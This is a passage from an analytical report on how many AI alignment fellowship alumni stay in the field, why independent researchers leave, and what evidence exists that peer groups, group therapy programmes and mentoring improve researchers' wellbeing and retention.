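Both extremes are very unlikely. If non-respondents stayed in the field half as often as respondents, retention would be about 57%. Actual retention is probably between that and 78%, since someone who has taken an unrelated job has little reason to fill in a careers survey from an old fellowship. But alumni busy at an AI company may have ignored it too.

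A few replies can change the survey's smaller percentages a lot. Only one respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. Two more people doing this work replied after the cut-off, and including them would raise the share to three out of 74 (4.1%). MATS warns against using the higher figure because it ignores other late replies. Still, a later look at alumni careers found about eight people in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, compared with 35 to one in the survey.

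The 78% also leaves out some people who stayed in the wider field. One respondent planned to keep working on AI policy in the US government, which fits neither alignment category well. Another, a postdoc working on unrelated topics, still thought about alignment in their spare time and could reasonably have answered either way.

### Looking people up instead of asking them

Evidence from another programme, AI Safety Camp, suggests that alumni surveys overstate how many participants work in the field. The camp puts newcomers into small research teams, and its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024). Only 24 people, about a tenth of all participants, answered the survey, and 17 of them (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Arb Research also looked up 101 participants from three of the camps, whether or not they had answered, and found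 that just under half had a publication on AI or AI safety. Many people work in the field without publishing, so response bias explains only part of the gap.

A closer comparison is the share of people whose careers the camp changed. In the survey, 4 of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal in getting them into alignment research. Arb Research looked up 101 people and found 8 (8%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. The twofold difference is rough because each group has so few people, but Arb Research trusted the lower figure more.

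MATS could have narrowed its range of 36% to 90% with fairly little effort by looking up a random sample of the 84 alumni who did not answer. If it had looked up 30 and found 20 of them in alignment, the estimate for all alumni would have been about 72%, give or take seven points.

BlueDot Impact surveyed all 342 participants in its 2022 alignment course and also looked them up. It judged that 18 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by 2024. Looking people up avoids most response bias, although it can miss those who leave little trace online. These totals measure entry into the field and can't be used to count departures, because a participant who joined a safety organisation in 2022 and quit in 2023 would appear in neither.

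### From 80% to 75%

In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before that year worked on AI safety or security. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS gave about the same figure for alumni in general. By August 2026, MATS put the share at 75% among those who had finished before 2026.

The drop could have happened without more people leaving. Suppose a third of the alumni in the newer figure had finished in 2025, and 80% of the others were still in the field. If 65% of the 2025 graduates were in the field, that would account for the whole drop, and some of the other 35% may just have needed more time to find work. Older alumni could also have left, or MATS could have changed how it counts.

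MATS does not explain how it produced either figure. After the 2024 survey, a staff member said that MATS was separately looking up where each alumnus worked. If the later figures come from that work, they are more reliable than the survey. But they may instead come from a survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025, which received 123 responses, about a quarter of its alumni. An unsigned analysis of MATS data describes those respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound.

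The 75% figure also doesn't measure how many people stay long term, because MATS has grown so quickly. MATS had about 446 alumni at the start of 2026, so the figure implies that about 110 were doing something else. Only about 156 of the 446 had finished by summer 2023. The other two-thirds had been out of the main programme for less than three years when MATS published the figure.

The collection of online profiles gives some support to the 80% figure, but that support is limited. It covered 647 people whose LinkedIn profiles listed one of nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal. Some were current fellows, who had not yet had a chance to leave. A third of the profiles came from MATS, so the data is only partly independent of MATS's own figure.

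The profiles probably cover between a third and a half of all alumni. If they cover half, and 80% of those people were in the field, then between 40% and 90% of all alumni were in the field, depending on the other half. People who move to unrelated work may drop the fellowship from their profile, though senior researchers may also drop it to avoid unwanted messages.

Other programmes publish even less. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of its first cohort work full-time in AI safety, but does not give the cohort's size, a date or a method. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 alumni who work on risks from advanced AI, out of more than 200 fellows. The list is a selection, so it can't provide a retention rate. It also seems out of date, since one person it places at a governance institute now works at Microsoft, according to the same page.

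### Five months after an extension

The most detailed follow-up covers the MATS extension from April to July 2024. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, and none of them left the programme early. About five months after it ended, 18 of the 36 took part in follow-up surveys and interviews.

Six of them (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were in doctoral programmes, and three (17%) were unemployed. One had co-founded a safety organisation. The number in ordinary jobs is less clear, because MATS gives 6% (one person) at technical safety organisations in one place and about 17% (three people) at established organisations in another. The second category may be broader.

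Of the 18 people, 61% worked full-time on AI safety and another 22% did some safety-related work. If both groups count as retained, the rate is 83%, slightly above the 78% in the alumni survey. But half of the 18 were independent or unemployed, and a retention rate doesn't distinguish an independent researcher whose money runs out next month from a permanent employee.

The sample is so small that each person accounts for nearly six percentage points. Half of the 36 people in the cohort did not take part, so the total number unemployed could have been anywhere from 3 to 21. Alumni who were struggling may have avoided the follow-up, or they may have been keen to tell MATS about it.

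People's plans had often not worked out. Near the end of the extension, 16 people described what they wanted to do next, and almost all gave a job at an existing organisation as their first or second choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do safety work at a leading AI company and went on to do it. One person joined such a company, but in a technical job outside safety. Doctorates were more achievable, and two people who had made one their first choice were doing one.

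MATS called the unemployment a partial failure of its own support for people leaving the programme. It pointed to a lack of backup plans, gaps in skills and experience, and a shortage of suitable jobs. Fellows on the current, longer extensions have more time to look for work while still being paid, so the 2024 results may be worse than a fellow would face now.

### Stable careers or a series of temporary posts?

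In 2025, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at established organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. This was at least four in ten of the about 450 researchers it had supported by then. But MATS does not say how many of these jobs are permanent, and the 49% in the 2024 survey included interns as well as employees.

Other alumni move from one temporary post to another. Of the 647 people with online profiles, 11.1% later did another of the fellowships. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA. These figures are probably too low, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles and current fellows have not had time to start another one.

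A second fellowship isn't necessarily a bad sign, since many students do several internships before their first job. It is more worrying when someone takes one because they have no other way to get paid. In the 2024 extension, a few people were unsure whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option. The new MATS Residency will give some researchers up to two more years, but they will then have to find another position.

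The job market helps explain why people who want to stay can remain stuck in temporary posts. At the end of ARENA's autumn 2025 bootcamp, four participants had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work, while 23 were applying for such work or planning to. MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd said in a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that safety teams were growing fast. But he said many people "do some moderate re-skilling and then can't get hired", because these teams want recruits who can soon manage others.

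Hiring can also take longer than a grant lasts. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with experienced career changers and people who hire them, describes one vacancy with 670 applicants. One applicant for another job, managing a small team, went through eight stages over eight months. A six-month grant that began on the day of such an application would end two months before the decision.

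### Two researchers and short funding

Retention figures don't show why people leave, and those who leave don't often write about it. An exception is rmoehn, a software developer in southern Japan, who published *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) after trying for four years to become an alignment researcher.

Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, funded rmoehn for nine months of that time. Two funds then rejected rmoehn's applications for more money. The budget was $5,000 a month, which also had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without a grant. AI Safety Camp accepted rmoehn and chose rmoehn's proposal for one of its teams, but rmoehn couldn't cover living costs during the camp.

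Money was the immediate problem, but probably not the only one. rmoehn lived far from other alignment researchers and did not want to move, for family reasons. rmoehn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field. rmoehn could have gone back to part-time work and tried again, but that no longer appealed. Software either works or it doesn't, whereas "Doing research always leaves me full of doubt", rmoehn wrote.

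It isn't clear whether rmoehn would have stayed with guaranteed funding for the next year. Another year might have been enough to fill the gaps in rmoehn's knowledge, or it might only have delayed a sensible decision to leave. Rmoehn also remained partly involved, spending several months later in 2020 coordinating applications for another AI Safety Camp, so a survey that December might have counted rmoehn as still in the field.

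The MATS alumnus who found short-term grants too stressful had not clearly left the field. They had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints, and were starting to doubt that their work would make a difference. Another respondent told MATS that the fellowship had made them feel out of place in the community and slowed their involvement, though they wondered whether this was for the better. People who drift away may have no clear leaving date, so whether a survey counts them as retained may depend on when it goes out.

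### What the evidence from other researchers predicts

Among the American doctoral students, 20% had left their programmes after three years and 31% after ten. The three-year figure is the better comparison for the 25% of MATS alumni outside the field, since most of them had finished MATS within the previous three years. The two rates are similar, but students who left their programmes may have stayed in their field, so losing 25% of MATS alumni is a bigger loss than the comparison suggests. However, MATS alumni have to find a new position within months, and some of the 25% may never have found one in the field.

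If exits from alignment slowed over time as they did among those students, a loss of 25% after three years would grow to about 39% after ten. This projection is very rough because the field is changing much faster than doctoral programmes did in the 1990s, but it does suggest that today's retention figures would overestimate how many people will still be in the field in 2036.

Biomedical evidence on late payments and narrowly missed grants suggests that independent researchers will leave more often than salaried ones, since they can face both problems every six months. But someone who loses a grant may find a job in the field, especially now that safety teams are growing. Independents probably leave the field at a higher rate than fellowship alumni as a whole, but any estimate of the difference would be a guess.

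### Why independents have no exit rate of their own

The available figures don't show the rate at which independent researchers leave the field. Calculating it would mean listing people who were independent on a given date and finding out what they were doing a year or two later. The 29% in the 2024 survey and the 33% in the extension follow-up describe people who were independent when MATS asked, so none of them had left. MATS did not report whether the people who had left the field had been independent before.

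Independent research is also often a stage between other positions. Some people in the extension follow-up were doing it while they looked for a permanent job. If three of six independent researchers join safety organisations, two carry on and one takes an ordinary software job, four have stopped being independent but only one has left the field. The label is imprecise as well, because someone living on savings between grants could call themselves independent or unemployed.

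Fellowship figures also leave out people who went straight from a job or a degree to a personal grant. Funders can follow these people more easily because they know whom they paid and when. They could produce the first usable exit rate for independents by checking whether everyone who received a personal grant in a given year was still in the field one, two and three years later. No funder appears to have published such a rate.

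## Do peer groups and group therapy help?

Isolation is one of the more likely causes of distress among researchers, so peer groups are an obvious and inexpensive response. However, there appear to be no controlled tests of peer support among alignment researchers. The evidence comes mainly from students, and the results vary a lot with the kind of peer support studied.

### Four things that people call peer support

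Informal circles form when people share an office, eat lunch together or keep up a group chat. They are supposed to give people a sense of belonging and show them that setbacks are normal. *Peer support in doctoral studies*, a study based on surveys and interviews, describes lunches, spontaneous conversations and writing groups as doing both. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities*, students said that empathy came mainly from fellow students, who were going through the same thing. One student who shared an office with five others thought these officemates might help more than the supervisor did. But sociable people probably find such circles more easily, so it is hard to tell how much the circles help.

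Peer mentoring pairs a newcomer with someone a year or two ahead. The mentor mostly supplies information, such as how long a funder usually takes to reply, and has no authority over the newcomer's work.

Members of a working group meet to get something done. Each might name a goal for the week and report on it at the next meeting. The group is supposed to help by giving members accountability and a sense of progress, with company as a by-product.

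In peer-led therapy, a trained layperson follows a manual to take a small group through a fixed series of psychological exercises. The exercises are supposed to produce most of the benefit, while the group keeps people practising. Because every group gets roughly the same content, researchers can test peer-led therapy much as they would any other treatment.

A weekly lunch might ease loneliness a lot without helping with panic attacks, so good results for one kind of support are weak evidence that another kind works.

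### What helps students in general?

A systematic review of peer support in higher education found 28 papers published up to May 2021. It sorted the programmes into peer learning (which resembles a working group), peer mentoring, and support groups. The support groups ranged from open-ended mutual help to structured courses in stress management.

Peer learning significantly reduced anxiety in two of three studies, and peer mentoring significantly reduced stress in five of eight. Support groups showed benefits less often, significantly reducing depression in one of four studies, anxiety in one of three and stress in one of three.

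This is only weak evidence that mentoring works better than support groups. The review counted significant results without pooling effect sizes, so a study of 20 students counted as much as a study of 500. One more success would have put support groups at two out of three for stress, about the same as mentoring. The reviewers also rated all five favourable mentoring studies as fair or poor.

The programmes also differed in which students they served. Most were for undergraduates, often in their first year, and only one study was limited to postgraduates. All four papers on students in later years were about support groups, and none found a significant benefit. Support groups may therefore have looked worse partly because they more often served students who had already settled in. Twenty of the 28 studies took no measurements after the programme ended, so they can't show whether any benefit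 lasted.

Stronger evidence on psychological programmes comes from *Mental health in university students* (Muriago, Chiccoli and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed 28 meta-analyses of randomised trials. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the programme, so the groups should be similar at the start. The table gives the most relevant results in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms than in the control group. The certainty ratings run from very low to high.

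| Programme | Control group received | Outcome | Effect (95% interval) | Trials | People | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Nothing, or a place on a waiting list | Depression | −0.60 (−0.75 to −0.45) | 42 | 2,581 | Moderate |
| Cognitive | Nothing, or a place on a waiting list | Anxiety | −0.48 (−0.62 to −0.34) | 32 | 1,507 | Moderate |
| Cognitive | Nothing, or a place on a waiting list | Distress | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.04) | 16 | 4,186 | Very low |
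| Cognitive | Another structured programme | Depression | −0.34 (−0.59 to −0.09) | 8 | 551 | Very low |
| Mindfulness | Nothing, or a place on a waiting list | Distress | −0.40 (−0.53 to −0.28) | 23 | 1,643 | Low |
| Mindfulness | Another structured programme | Distress | −0.08 (−0.33 to 0.16) | 6 | 605 | Very low |
| Social support | Nothing, or a place on a waiting list | Anxiety | −0.83 (−1.27 to −0.39) | 2 | 126 | Very low |
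| Social support | Nothing, or a place on a waiting list | Depression | −0.22 (−0.62 to 0.18) | 2 | 146 | Very low |

Social support programmes are the most similar to an ordinary peer group. Their effect on anxiety is the largest in the table, but it comes from only two trials with 126 people in total, and their effect on depression could easily be zero.

Cognitive programmes, which teach people to change unhelpful patterns of thought, have the best evidence, but the estimated effect of 0.60 on depression is probably too high. Smaller trials tended to find larger effects, which often happens when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. The largest trial found almost no effect (−0.07).

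The benefits also look smaller when the control group gets another structured programme, so some of the improvement may come from attention, a regular appointment or the expectation of feeling better. This matters to a funder choosing between therapy groups and a weekly working session, because the simpler option might do nearly as well.

Muriago and colleagues' main results give one estimate per outcome without a length of follow-up, so they don't show how long the effects last. The trials also mix online and in-person programmes and many kinds of guidance, so it is impossible to isolate what peers contribute.

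### Three randomised trials with doctoral students

There is much less evidence on doctoral students. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Mental Health and Well-Being of Doctoral Students*, searched four databases up to September 2025 and found 11 studies of interventions. They label three of these as randomised trials, which had 253 participants in total.

In an American trial, 66 students received brief coaching by phone. Some planned more pleasant activities, some tackled goals they had been avoiding, and a control group only monitored what they did. Those who tackled avoided goals had less burnout and higher wellbeing than the control group, immediately and a week later. Another trial compared 34 students who received a recording for daily mindfulness practice with 38 others. In the mindfulness group, depression fell and hope and resilience rose.

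The third trial, in the Netherlands, randomised 115 doctoral students to one of two five-week online courses or a waiting list, and followed them for three months. Both courses trained hope, confidence, resilience and optimism. The course that also trained self-compassion took longer to work but improved wellbeing more.

None of these trials tested a peer group, and none of the 11 studies lists leaving the doctorate as an outcome. The closest study looked at a series of workshops in Spain and Estonia, where 82 students set goals, gave each other feedback and tracked their progress. Guo and Liu report that thoughts of dropping out became less common. But the study did not use random assignment, and many people who think about quitting never do.

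Some of the other studies did involve peers. A non-randomised study of 97 doctoral students in Spain tested a programme of six three-hour sessions, each split between outdoor games and peer support. The programme reduced distress and improved some measures of wellbeing. A study of 100 doctoral researchers in Canada found similar benefits from a three-day writing retreat, and the students who felt they had got more done, or who had socialised more, tended to benefit most. This fits the idea that working groups help through both progress and company. However, most people would probably feel better shortly after three days away with meals provided, and the benefit may not have lasted.

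Students seem to want peer support. For *A PhD is just going to somehow break you* (Newlands, Markan and colleagues, 2025), doctoral students interviewed 19 others from one department at an English university, individually or in focus groups. The participants wanted informal support from people who understood their particular kind of work. One described losing two months of work to contaminated cell cultures, which friends outside research couldn't appreciate. Participants especially wanted support at the start of the doctorate and before major examinations.

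Some also said they didn't ask for help because they worried about their reputation, or that a small problem would turn into a formal process. Others thought suffering was simply part of a doctorate. One said, "everyone assumes that everyone is struggling, so no one seeks help."

Newlands and colleagues asked students what peer support they would like, but did not measure whether it worked. Guo and Liu's table of interventions overstates the study's key outcome by listing peer support as an effective complement to existing services. The interviews are still useful for designing a group.

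### Rethink Wellbeing's therapy groups

The most relevant programme for alignment researchers is probably the CBT Lab. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit founded in 2023, runs it for people in and around the effective altruism movement. The programme teaches techniques for accepting difficult feelings as well as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that go with them.

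In the winter 2026–27 cohort, a trained volunteer leads a group of about five people through eight weekly 90-minute sessions, with a ninth in week 12. Participants also read and practise between sessions, which brings the total to four or five hours a week. A clinical psychologist supervises the programme. Grants cover the cost, and participants pay a deposit of up to $200, which they get back if they attend at least eight sessions and complete the surveys.

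About a third of past participants were students, and others worked at organisations that include the Center for AI Safety. The published results don't report alignment researchers separately. The programme excluded people in acute crisis and people who rated their own social skills as very low, according to the registration for Rethink Wellbeing's 2024 study, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of a Guided Online Self-Help Program* (2024). These rules are sensible for a group led by volunteers, but the results therefore don't cover the most unwell applicants and may miss some of the most isolated.

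*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the standard format with 218 participants across three yearly cohorts. Several of the researchers have worked for Rethink Wellbeing. The researchers combined scales for depression, anxiety and related problems into one measure of mental health burden. By week 12, burden had fallen by 0.46 to 0.53 standard deviations, depending on the cohort, and self-reported productivity had risen by 0.37 to 0.52.

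Depression was measured with the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Average scores started between 8.6 and 9.9, just under the usual cut-off of 10, and fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points. Anxiety scores fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points, but the fall was statistically significant only in 2025. Attendance averaged 81% to 90%, which is high for an online course.

Loss to follow-up was moderate in the standard format. Of the 59 people who started it in 2024, eight dropped out and three missed the week-12 survey, so the results come from the other 48, according to Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact*. Losses seem to have been higher across all of that year's formats combined. Judging by the statistics Kuhlmeier and colleagues report, the week-12 comparison of depression scores included only about 95 of 137 participants.

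The programme's biggest weakness as evidence is that it had no untreated control group. The 2024 registration describes the study as a controlled trial, but the controls were other versions of the same programme, and participants chose their own version. Rethink Wellbeing now states that nobody was randomised and that the results are "not causal estimates". In 2023, more than 350 people applied for the programme and 42 attended. If Rethink Wellbeing had chosen randomly from the suitable applicants and surveyed them all, those not chosen would have been a good control group. It planned a randomised trial for 2024, but ran the comparison of self-chosen versions instead.

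One version in that comparison cut the group sessions from nine to three, and its participants attended only 51% of their sessions, compared with 81% in the standard format. Another version replaced CBT with Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts. Kuhlmeier and colleagues still found no reliable differences between the three versions in mental health or productivity at week 12.

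The workbook may matter more than the meetings, or most participants might have improved anyway. Improvement looked most consistent in the standard format, but the groups were also small (57, 43 and 37 people), so a real advantage for that format could easily have gone undetected.

### Would the extra hours have come anyway?

In 2023, Rethink Wellbeing reported a gain of five to nine productive hours a week. In 2024 it reported eight, and its staff have since suggested four to eight. In *Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy*, Akin gives six to eight hours for the three cohorts together. Even four hours a week would be remarkable, since it is about a tenth of a full-time job.

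The main reason for doubt is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Suppose a researcher usually manages 30 productive hours a week but sometimes only 20. They are most likely to sign up for help after a run of bad weeks. Three months later they will probably be back near 30, whether or not they attended any sessions.

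Rethink Wellbeing stresses that it has replicated its results three years in a row. That makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because people in each cohort may sign up when they are feeling worse than usual.

Rethink Wellbeing explains how it reached its 2024 figure of eight hours, which allows a rough check. Participants reported working 2.7 more hours a week. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which Rethink Wellbeing converted into another 5.2 hours. The conversion implies that participants worked about 27 hours a week on average.

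The test needs an assumption about how stable people's answers are. If answers twelve weeks apart have a correlation of 0.6, a group that starts below average will close 40% of the gap without any help. If similar people work 34 hours a week, participants would start seven hours behind and regain 2.8 of them, so regression to the mean could explain the entire increase in hours worked. The questionnaire covers only the past seven days, so the true correlation might be lower and the rebound larger. But some participants may always work 27 hours, which would make the rebound smaller.

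The rise in self-rated productivity is harder to explain this way. To rebound by 19 percentage points, participants would have had to start almost 50 points below similar people, which seems too much. If they started 25 points below, they would regain ten points, worth about 2.7 hours. That leaves 2.5 of the original eight hours.

Those 2.5 hours might be a real effect of the programme, or they might reflect the hopes of participants who had put some 50 hours into it. One reader of the 2023 results asked whether participants might feel expected to show a gain, and Rethink Wellbeing replied that it did not plan to emphasise productivity during the sessions. That probably reduces the pressure, but participants still knew the programme's purpose when they filled in the survey.

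By the same calculation, most of the improvement in depression would have happened anyway. If similar people average 5 on the PHQ-8, a group that starts at 9 would fall by 1.6 points without help. Scores actually fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points.

The student trials provide a separate check because their control groups also had time to recover. Muriago and colleagues found that, compared with no programme, cognitive programmes reduced distress by an extra 0.21 standard deviations and depression by an extra 0.60. CBT Lab participants improved by about 0.5 standard deviations overall. The programme could have caused all of that improvement if its true effect is nearer 0.60. If the effect is 0.21, the programme caused about 40% of the improvement, and applying the same share to productivity would reduce the eight hours to about three. The lower figure seems more realistic because the largest trials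 found small effects.

A real gain of two or three hours a week is therefore a reasonable guess, though the evidence is also consistent with no gain. People who dropped out may have gained less, which would lower the average further. At a gain of 2.5 hours a week, a participant would need about five months to recover the time spent on the programme. Rethink Wellbeing's estimate of the financial value assumes that the gain lasts a full year, but its published results stop at week 12.

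The CBT Lab is still a reasonable choice for a researcher who feels low. It is free, participants like it, and its techniques have some support from randomised trials. The case for joining rests more on feeling better than on getting an extra day's work done each week.

### Feeling better and staying in research

Even if a well-run trial found that therapy groups reduced symptoms, it would not show that they keep people in research. Many people leave for reasons that therapy doesn't address, such as a grant ending or another job paying better.

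Suppose that 25 of 100 researchers leave the field within three years, five of them mainly because of poor mental health. A programme that prevented half of those five departures would greatly help the people concerned, but it would reduce total attrition only from 25% to 22.5%. A trial would need about 4,500 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, which is several times the number of staff counted in the whole field in 2025. This is one reason studies measure symptoms, which change faster and in more people.

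Feeling better can also help someone leave research. A less anxious person may find it easier to turn down another short grant or admit that the work doesn't suit them. Rethink Wellbeing quotes one participant, a doctoral student in technical AI safety, who said the programme had helped with "a very scary, big but good career decision". The announcement doesn't mention whether the student stayed in research, though that choice may not matter for the student's wellbeing.

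In 2024, one in five participants in Rethink Wellbeing's programme felt more committed to the ideas of effective altruism because of it, and none felt less committed. This doesn't show whether they stayed in research, because committed people can still run out of money or decide to support the movement in other ways. The 2024 registration also lists dropout as an outcome, but this means leaving the programme rather than leaving research.

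A peer group could keep people in the field without reducing their symptoms. Someone in a weekly working group might find a co-author there, or hear about a vacancy a month before their grant runs out. If their depression score didn't change, researchers who measured only symptoms would conclude that the group had failed.

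## Does mentorship keep researchers well and in the field?

Peers can reassure a researcher that every project goes badly at times, but judging whether a particular project is worth continuing usually takes someone more experienced. The best evidence on whether such advice keeps people in research comes from CeMENT, a mentoring programme for women economists that chose its participants by lottery.

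### A mentoring workshop with a lottery

The American Economic Association set up the CeMENT mentoring workshops because too few women were reaching tenure, the permanent post that assistant professors have to win within a few years. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) describes the first three workshops. Applicants were on average about three years past their doctorate, and most already had academic jobs.

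Each workshop lasted two days. Participants joined groups of four or five women in the same research area, each led by one or two senior women. Everyone circulated a paper or grant proposal beforehand, and the groups spent about an hour on each. The senior economists also held panels on publishing, grants, teaching, tenure and work-life balance.

More than 80 people applied each time. The organisers sorted eligible applicants by research area and drew lots within each area, so in a group of eight, five might get a place and the other three would join the control group. They told everyone the choice was random, so the women in the control group, unlike the scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant, had no reason to take the rejection as a judgment of their work.

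Small lotteries can still produce uneven groups. In 2006, every applicant from a top-ten department happened to win a place. Blau and colleagues therefore also measured how much each woman's record had changed since before the workshop. On this measure, participants in the 2004 workshop had gained 0.5 more publications than the control group after one year and 2.4 more after five.

### Publications, tenure and staying in academia

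*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 women who entered the lottery for one of the six workshops held between 2004 and 2014. The lottery gave 202 of them a place and put the other 163 in the control group. The researchers checked the women's careers in autumn 2018, four to fourteen years after the workshops.

Women in the control group could apply again, and 28 of them eventually attended. Ginther and colleagues compared the original lottery groups and scaled up the difference to account for this. Comparing everyone who attended with everyone who didn't would be misleading, since women who reapply may be unusually determined. If all of the treatment group and 17% of the control group attended, a gap of nine percentage points between the groups implies that attending had an effect of about eleven percentage points.

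The table shows their main estimates. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of attending (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74% | +11.0 points (0.0 to 22.0) |
| Such a job at a top-100 institution | 28% | +15.9 points (4.7 to 27.1) |
| Tenure anywhere | 55% | −5.3 points (−16.9 to 6.3) |
| Tenure at a top-50 institution | 13% | +9.3 points (1.3 to 17.3) |
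| Tenure at an unranked institution | 19% | −12.0 points (−21.6 to −2.4) |
| Job outside academia | 23% | −9.5 points (−19.9 to 0.9) |
| Publications before tenure | 7.3 | +1.6 (0.4 to 2.8) |
| Federal research grants before tenure | 0.27 | +0.15 (−0.03 to 0.33) |

For every nine women who attended, the workshop kept about one more in a tenured or tenure-track job. That would be a remarkably large effect for a two-day workshop, but the true effect could be close to zero. The estimates for publications and for jobs at top-100 institutions are more certain. The estimate for grants is not statistically significant, although the paper's text describes it as significant.

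There was no clear effect on tenure overall, because participants were more likely to have tenure at a highly ranked institution but less likely to have it at an unranked one. The first and third rows imply that participants were about 16 percentage points more likely to be on the tenure track without having tenure yet. Some of them may since have failed to get tenure and left academia, so the effect on staying may have shrunk after 2018.

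In *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, Ginther and Na (2021) used data on 512 women from eight workshops to study how mentoring increased publications. Participants gained about three more coauthors before tenure than the control group, and these extra coauthors accounted for roughly two-thirds of the extra publications. Most of the coauthors came from outside the workshop, and participants had written only 20 papers with a mentor or another member of their cohort. Ginther and Na concluded that the information and advice helped women build networks elsewhere.

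### Would it work for people without a post?

CeMENT helped assistant professors stay in academic careers, but they already had a salary, a department and several years before the tenure decision. An independent researcher still has to find a job or another grant. If twenty safety jobs are open and a hundred people could do them, mentoring the applicants will mostly change who gets hired. It could increase the number of hires only where organisations leave posts empty for lack of suitable people, which seems to happen with more senior posts.

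Another problem is that the gains in publications were small after one year and took three to five years to become substantial. A researcher on a six-month grant might run out of money long before good advice led to more publications.

A senior economist has probably sat on tenure committees and can explain what they look for. Alignment research is younger than economics and changes faster, so a mentor's advice about which work will impress an employer may be out of date within a year or two.

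CeMENT's applicants were also unusually committed. More than nine in ten planned to be in academia ten years later, and most already had a mentor. The study therefore can't show how much a first mentor would help, and the benefit could easily be larger.

In Ginther and Na's study, the workshop added about 1.6 publications for women whose first job was outside academia or at an unranked institution, compared with 1.3 for women who had started at ranked institutions. This is the most encouraging result for independents, though these women still had employers.

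The published evaluations of CeMENT did not measure wellbeing. A woman who stayed in academia because of the workshop might have been happier in the job she would otherwise have taken.

### Supervision and doctoral students' wellbeing

The evidence on wellbeing comes from surveys of doctoral students, in which the link with supervision is fairly weak. In their Barcelona survey, Krieger and colleagues asked students to rate 13 statements about their supervision. Students who were more satisfied with it tended to have fewer symptoms of anxiety (a correlation of −0.18) and depression (−0.21). Satisfaction with supervision would account for only 3% to 4% of the variation in symptoms.

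The correlation with life satisfaction was stronger, at 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. After adjusting for sex, anxiety and depression, Krieger and colleagues still found this link in the health sciences, the natural sciences and mathematics, and the humanities, but not in the social sciences. Good supervision may therefore improve students' life satisfaction more than their symptoms.

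But the students answered every question in the same survey, so the cause could run the other way. Depressed students may judge their supervisors more harshly, or cancel meetings and miss deadlines until the supervisor gives up on them. A failing project could also make students miserable and damage their relationship with the supervisor. Each of these would produce a correlation even if supervision had no effect on mental health.

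The correlation could also make good supervision look less helpful than it is, if the kindest supervisors attract the students who are struggling most. Researchers could learn more by following students whose supervisor retires or moves to another university for reasons unrelated to the students.

Other results are mixed. The Flemish survey found slightly more distress among students with hands-off supervisors. In an earlier Spanish study that Krieger and colleagues cite, satisfaction with the supervisor did not significantly predict mental health problems. All of these students had a supervisor, so the surveys can't show what happens to someone who has none.

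### What alignment fellows say about mentors and peers

Of the 72 alumni who responded to MATS's 2024 survey, 72% considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. 82% thought the same of their peers, a difference of about seven people.

Whether mentors or peers rank higher depends on the question asked. For the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that 38% of fellows chose mentorship as the most valuable element and about 31% chose their peers. The effects of mentors and peers are also hard to separate, because fellows often learn from whoever is available. One fellow whose mentor was barely involved in the project got enough guidance from another fellow and a research manager.

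Alumni got less value from mentors who had very little time or little mentoring experience. The most valuable mentors had plenty of both, and several worked at leading AI companies. In winter 2023–24, the typical mentor spent about two hours a week communicating with each fellow. One remote fellow described working mostly alone and, near the end, meeting the mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week, mainly to report progress.

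### What research managers do

MATS originally offered optional coaching on productivity, planning and careers. In autumn 2023, it tried a more systematic approach with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member met each fellow weekly to ask about progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then compiled the answers into a weekly report. Perez said the reports provided almost all of the value of the one-to-one meetings with fellows, and MATS adopted the model more widely.

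*About my Job*, an account by a MATS research manager who worked in London in 2025, describes a typical week. The manager meets each fellow for about half an hour to talk about progress and wellbeing, plan experiments, set goals and work out what to ask the mentor. The manager spends another hour or so per fellow commenting on drafts, helping with job and grant applications, and solving practical problems, though this varies a lot from week to week. The manager also writes notes for the mentor, leaving out anything sensitive.

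Much of this requires little technical knowledge. A manager can ask what a fellow is most uncertain about, or why one experiment should come before another, without following every detail. Knowing when to object is harder. *About my Job* warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can leave a fellow running experiments that won't show anything useful.

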